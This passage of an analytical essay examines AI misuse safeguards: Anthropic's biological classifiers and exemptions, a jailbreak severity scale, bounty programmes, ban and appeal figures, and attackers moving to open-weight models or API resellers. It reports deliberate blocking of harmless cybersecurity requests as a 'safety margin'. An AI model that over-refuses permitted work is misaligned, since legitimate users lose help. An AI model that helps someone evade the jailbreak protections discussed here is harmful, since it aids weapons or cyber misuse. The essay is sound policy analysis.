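In Anthropic's February report, account-level controls play a small part in preventing biological misuse. The company relies mainly on classifiers that block dangerous answers in real time. The published list of measures for its strongest models doesn't include account bans, although Anthropic withheld one item for safety reasons. It had also given less priority to monitoring conversations afterwards, because it hadn't found the results useful enough to act on.

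Verification matters mainly for customers whose work requires access without those classifiers. Anthropic vets these customers by hand. One life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users have them. Since November 2025 Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organisations to individual employees who need them, which reduces the number of accounts worth stealing. It considers misuse of an exemption unlikely but "not implausible".

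Cybersecurity safeguards depend more on who the user is. OpenAI combined monitoring, strikes, bans and identity checks for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to the model's system card. For Fable 5, Anthropic uses classifiers, access controls and later monitoring. Anthropic blocks penetration testing and exploit development until it has better ways to limit them to "known good actors".

Anthropic also proposes a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which partly addresses resale. A jailbreak scores higher if it is easy to obtain, works on many tasks and takes little skill to use. A secret technique that took months of specialist work therefore scores higher once somebody publishes it, even though the model hasn't changed.

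Anthropic doesn't promise that a safeguard will last for a particular time, and says in its roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". In its February report, though, Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks of its protection against biological misuse to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It knew of none in at least the preceding six months, but fixing the ones that testers had found privately took longer than it had hoped.

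Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). This is the nearest thing to a schedule for retesting. The company also generally runs a dedicated bounty before significantly changing its classifiers. New attacks can appear between reports, so it relies on bounties and outside intelligence to notice them.

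A safety case also has to show that the developer will keep its safeguards running. Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on traffic from its contractors for 11 months, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The control was not applied, as on the Australian platforms that never asked children their age, so no estimate of evasion effort would have revealed the failure.

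### Whether delay stops the right people

Anthropic, like Clymer and colleagues, expects delay to stop most novices. In Anthropic's view, a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works for only a few days, or makes the answers worse, would be of limited use. Most of the jailbreaks its testers found did seem to make the answers worse, though Anthropic had done only limited testing of this.

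The lack of public jailbreaks supports this view, especially since more than 100 hackers a month took part in the bounty. But Anthropic admits that its failure to find jailbreaks in private forums could mean it didn't get into the right ones. It also can't rule out that a novice could get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help.

Anthropic's record of misuse is also consistent with deterrence. Anthropic found that only one of the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, a case of distillation, involved its most capable Fable or Mythos models. However, Anthropic didn't announce the first Mythos model until April, and it can't count operations it didn't detect.

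The opposing argument is that the most dangerous users have the most money, skill and patience. Anthropic acknowledges that sophisticated actors know how to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that such attackers may avoid Anthropic's monitoring by using open-source models or other providers, so Anthropic's reports probably understate what these attackers do. A well-funded group working on one weapon also needs only a jailbreak that works for its subject, not a universal one.

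In the invented example, safeguards reduce expected successes from 4.5 to 1.5, or by two thirds. If the most persistent users, who make ten attempts a year, can pay to avoid all delay, successes fall only to 2.4, a reduction of 47%. If each of their successes also does ten times as much damage as anyone else's, the safeguards prevent just 12% of total harm. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how strongly the ability to evade safeguards correlates with the ability to do damage.

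Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their case to novices. Anthropic's February report assesses better-resourced groups separately and rates the risk as low because Claude Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough to help them develop new biological weapons. This argument weakens as models improve. Anthropic plans to extend its classifiers once a model can provide that help, but says that blocking every relevant use could seriously slow beneficial research.

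Safeguards against misuse already restrict legitimate users. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless cybersecurity requests on Fable 5 so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and this "safety margin" is larger than for earlier models. Independent researchers face similar limits in OpenAI's cyber programme.

Ban figures give only a rough idea of how often Anthropic restricts the wrong people. Anthropic reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans. The share of mistaken bans could be higher than 0.4%, because some honest users don't appeal. If relays opened many of the banned accounts, the total is also a poor measure of how many people lost access.

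These burdens are easier to justify where there is evidence that delay stops people. That evidence is better for long projects by novices than for quick tasks or well-funded groups, but an identity check burdens honest users in all three cases.

### Moving to open-weight models

Someone who doesn't want to evade a closed model's safeguards can use an open-weight model instead. Suppose an open model in the invented example gives novices a 1%, 3% or 8% chance of success, depending on how long they persist. Their chances are better than with the guarded assistant, so they switch, and expected successes rise from 1.5 to 2.3 a year. The safeguards now prevent 2.2 successes a year instead of 3.

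The developer's safety case also becomes easier to make. If the baseline includes the open model, the guarded assistant no longer adds any risk, even though the world has become more dangerous. Anthropic's severity scale uses this kind of moving baseline. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021 would have been severe, but the same result would score zero today because every scanner can detect it.

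The best open models trail the best closed ones by some months, but an article in Lawfare argues that open models are already good enough to undermine restrictions on closed ones. It cites an independent evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi 2.5, which came out in late January 2026, one to two months after Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Kimi was competitive with them on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so it trailed them in capability by more than the time between their releases.

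An attacker who needs the strongest model still has a reason to evade a gate, but someone who wants help with well-known attacks may not. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted a similar split in an earlier assessment. It expected that only highly capable states would realise AI's full potential in advanced cyber operations before 2027, while most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

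In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, is about software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to this software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

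The finding shows that attackers have two ways around a provider's controls, but not how many use each. It also doesn't establish that the controls displaced attackers to open models, because attackers may have chosen those models for their price without encountering an access control. Resellers' customers may also want a discount more than a better model. To separate these motives, investigators would need to know what attackers had tried first and whether a provider had blocked them.

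The NCSC found that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and that standard security practices would have prevented nearly all of them. In Clymer and colleagues' calculation, these practices lower an attacker's chance of success regardless of how much effort evasion takes, so they also work against people who use an open model or buy access from a reseller.
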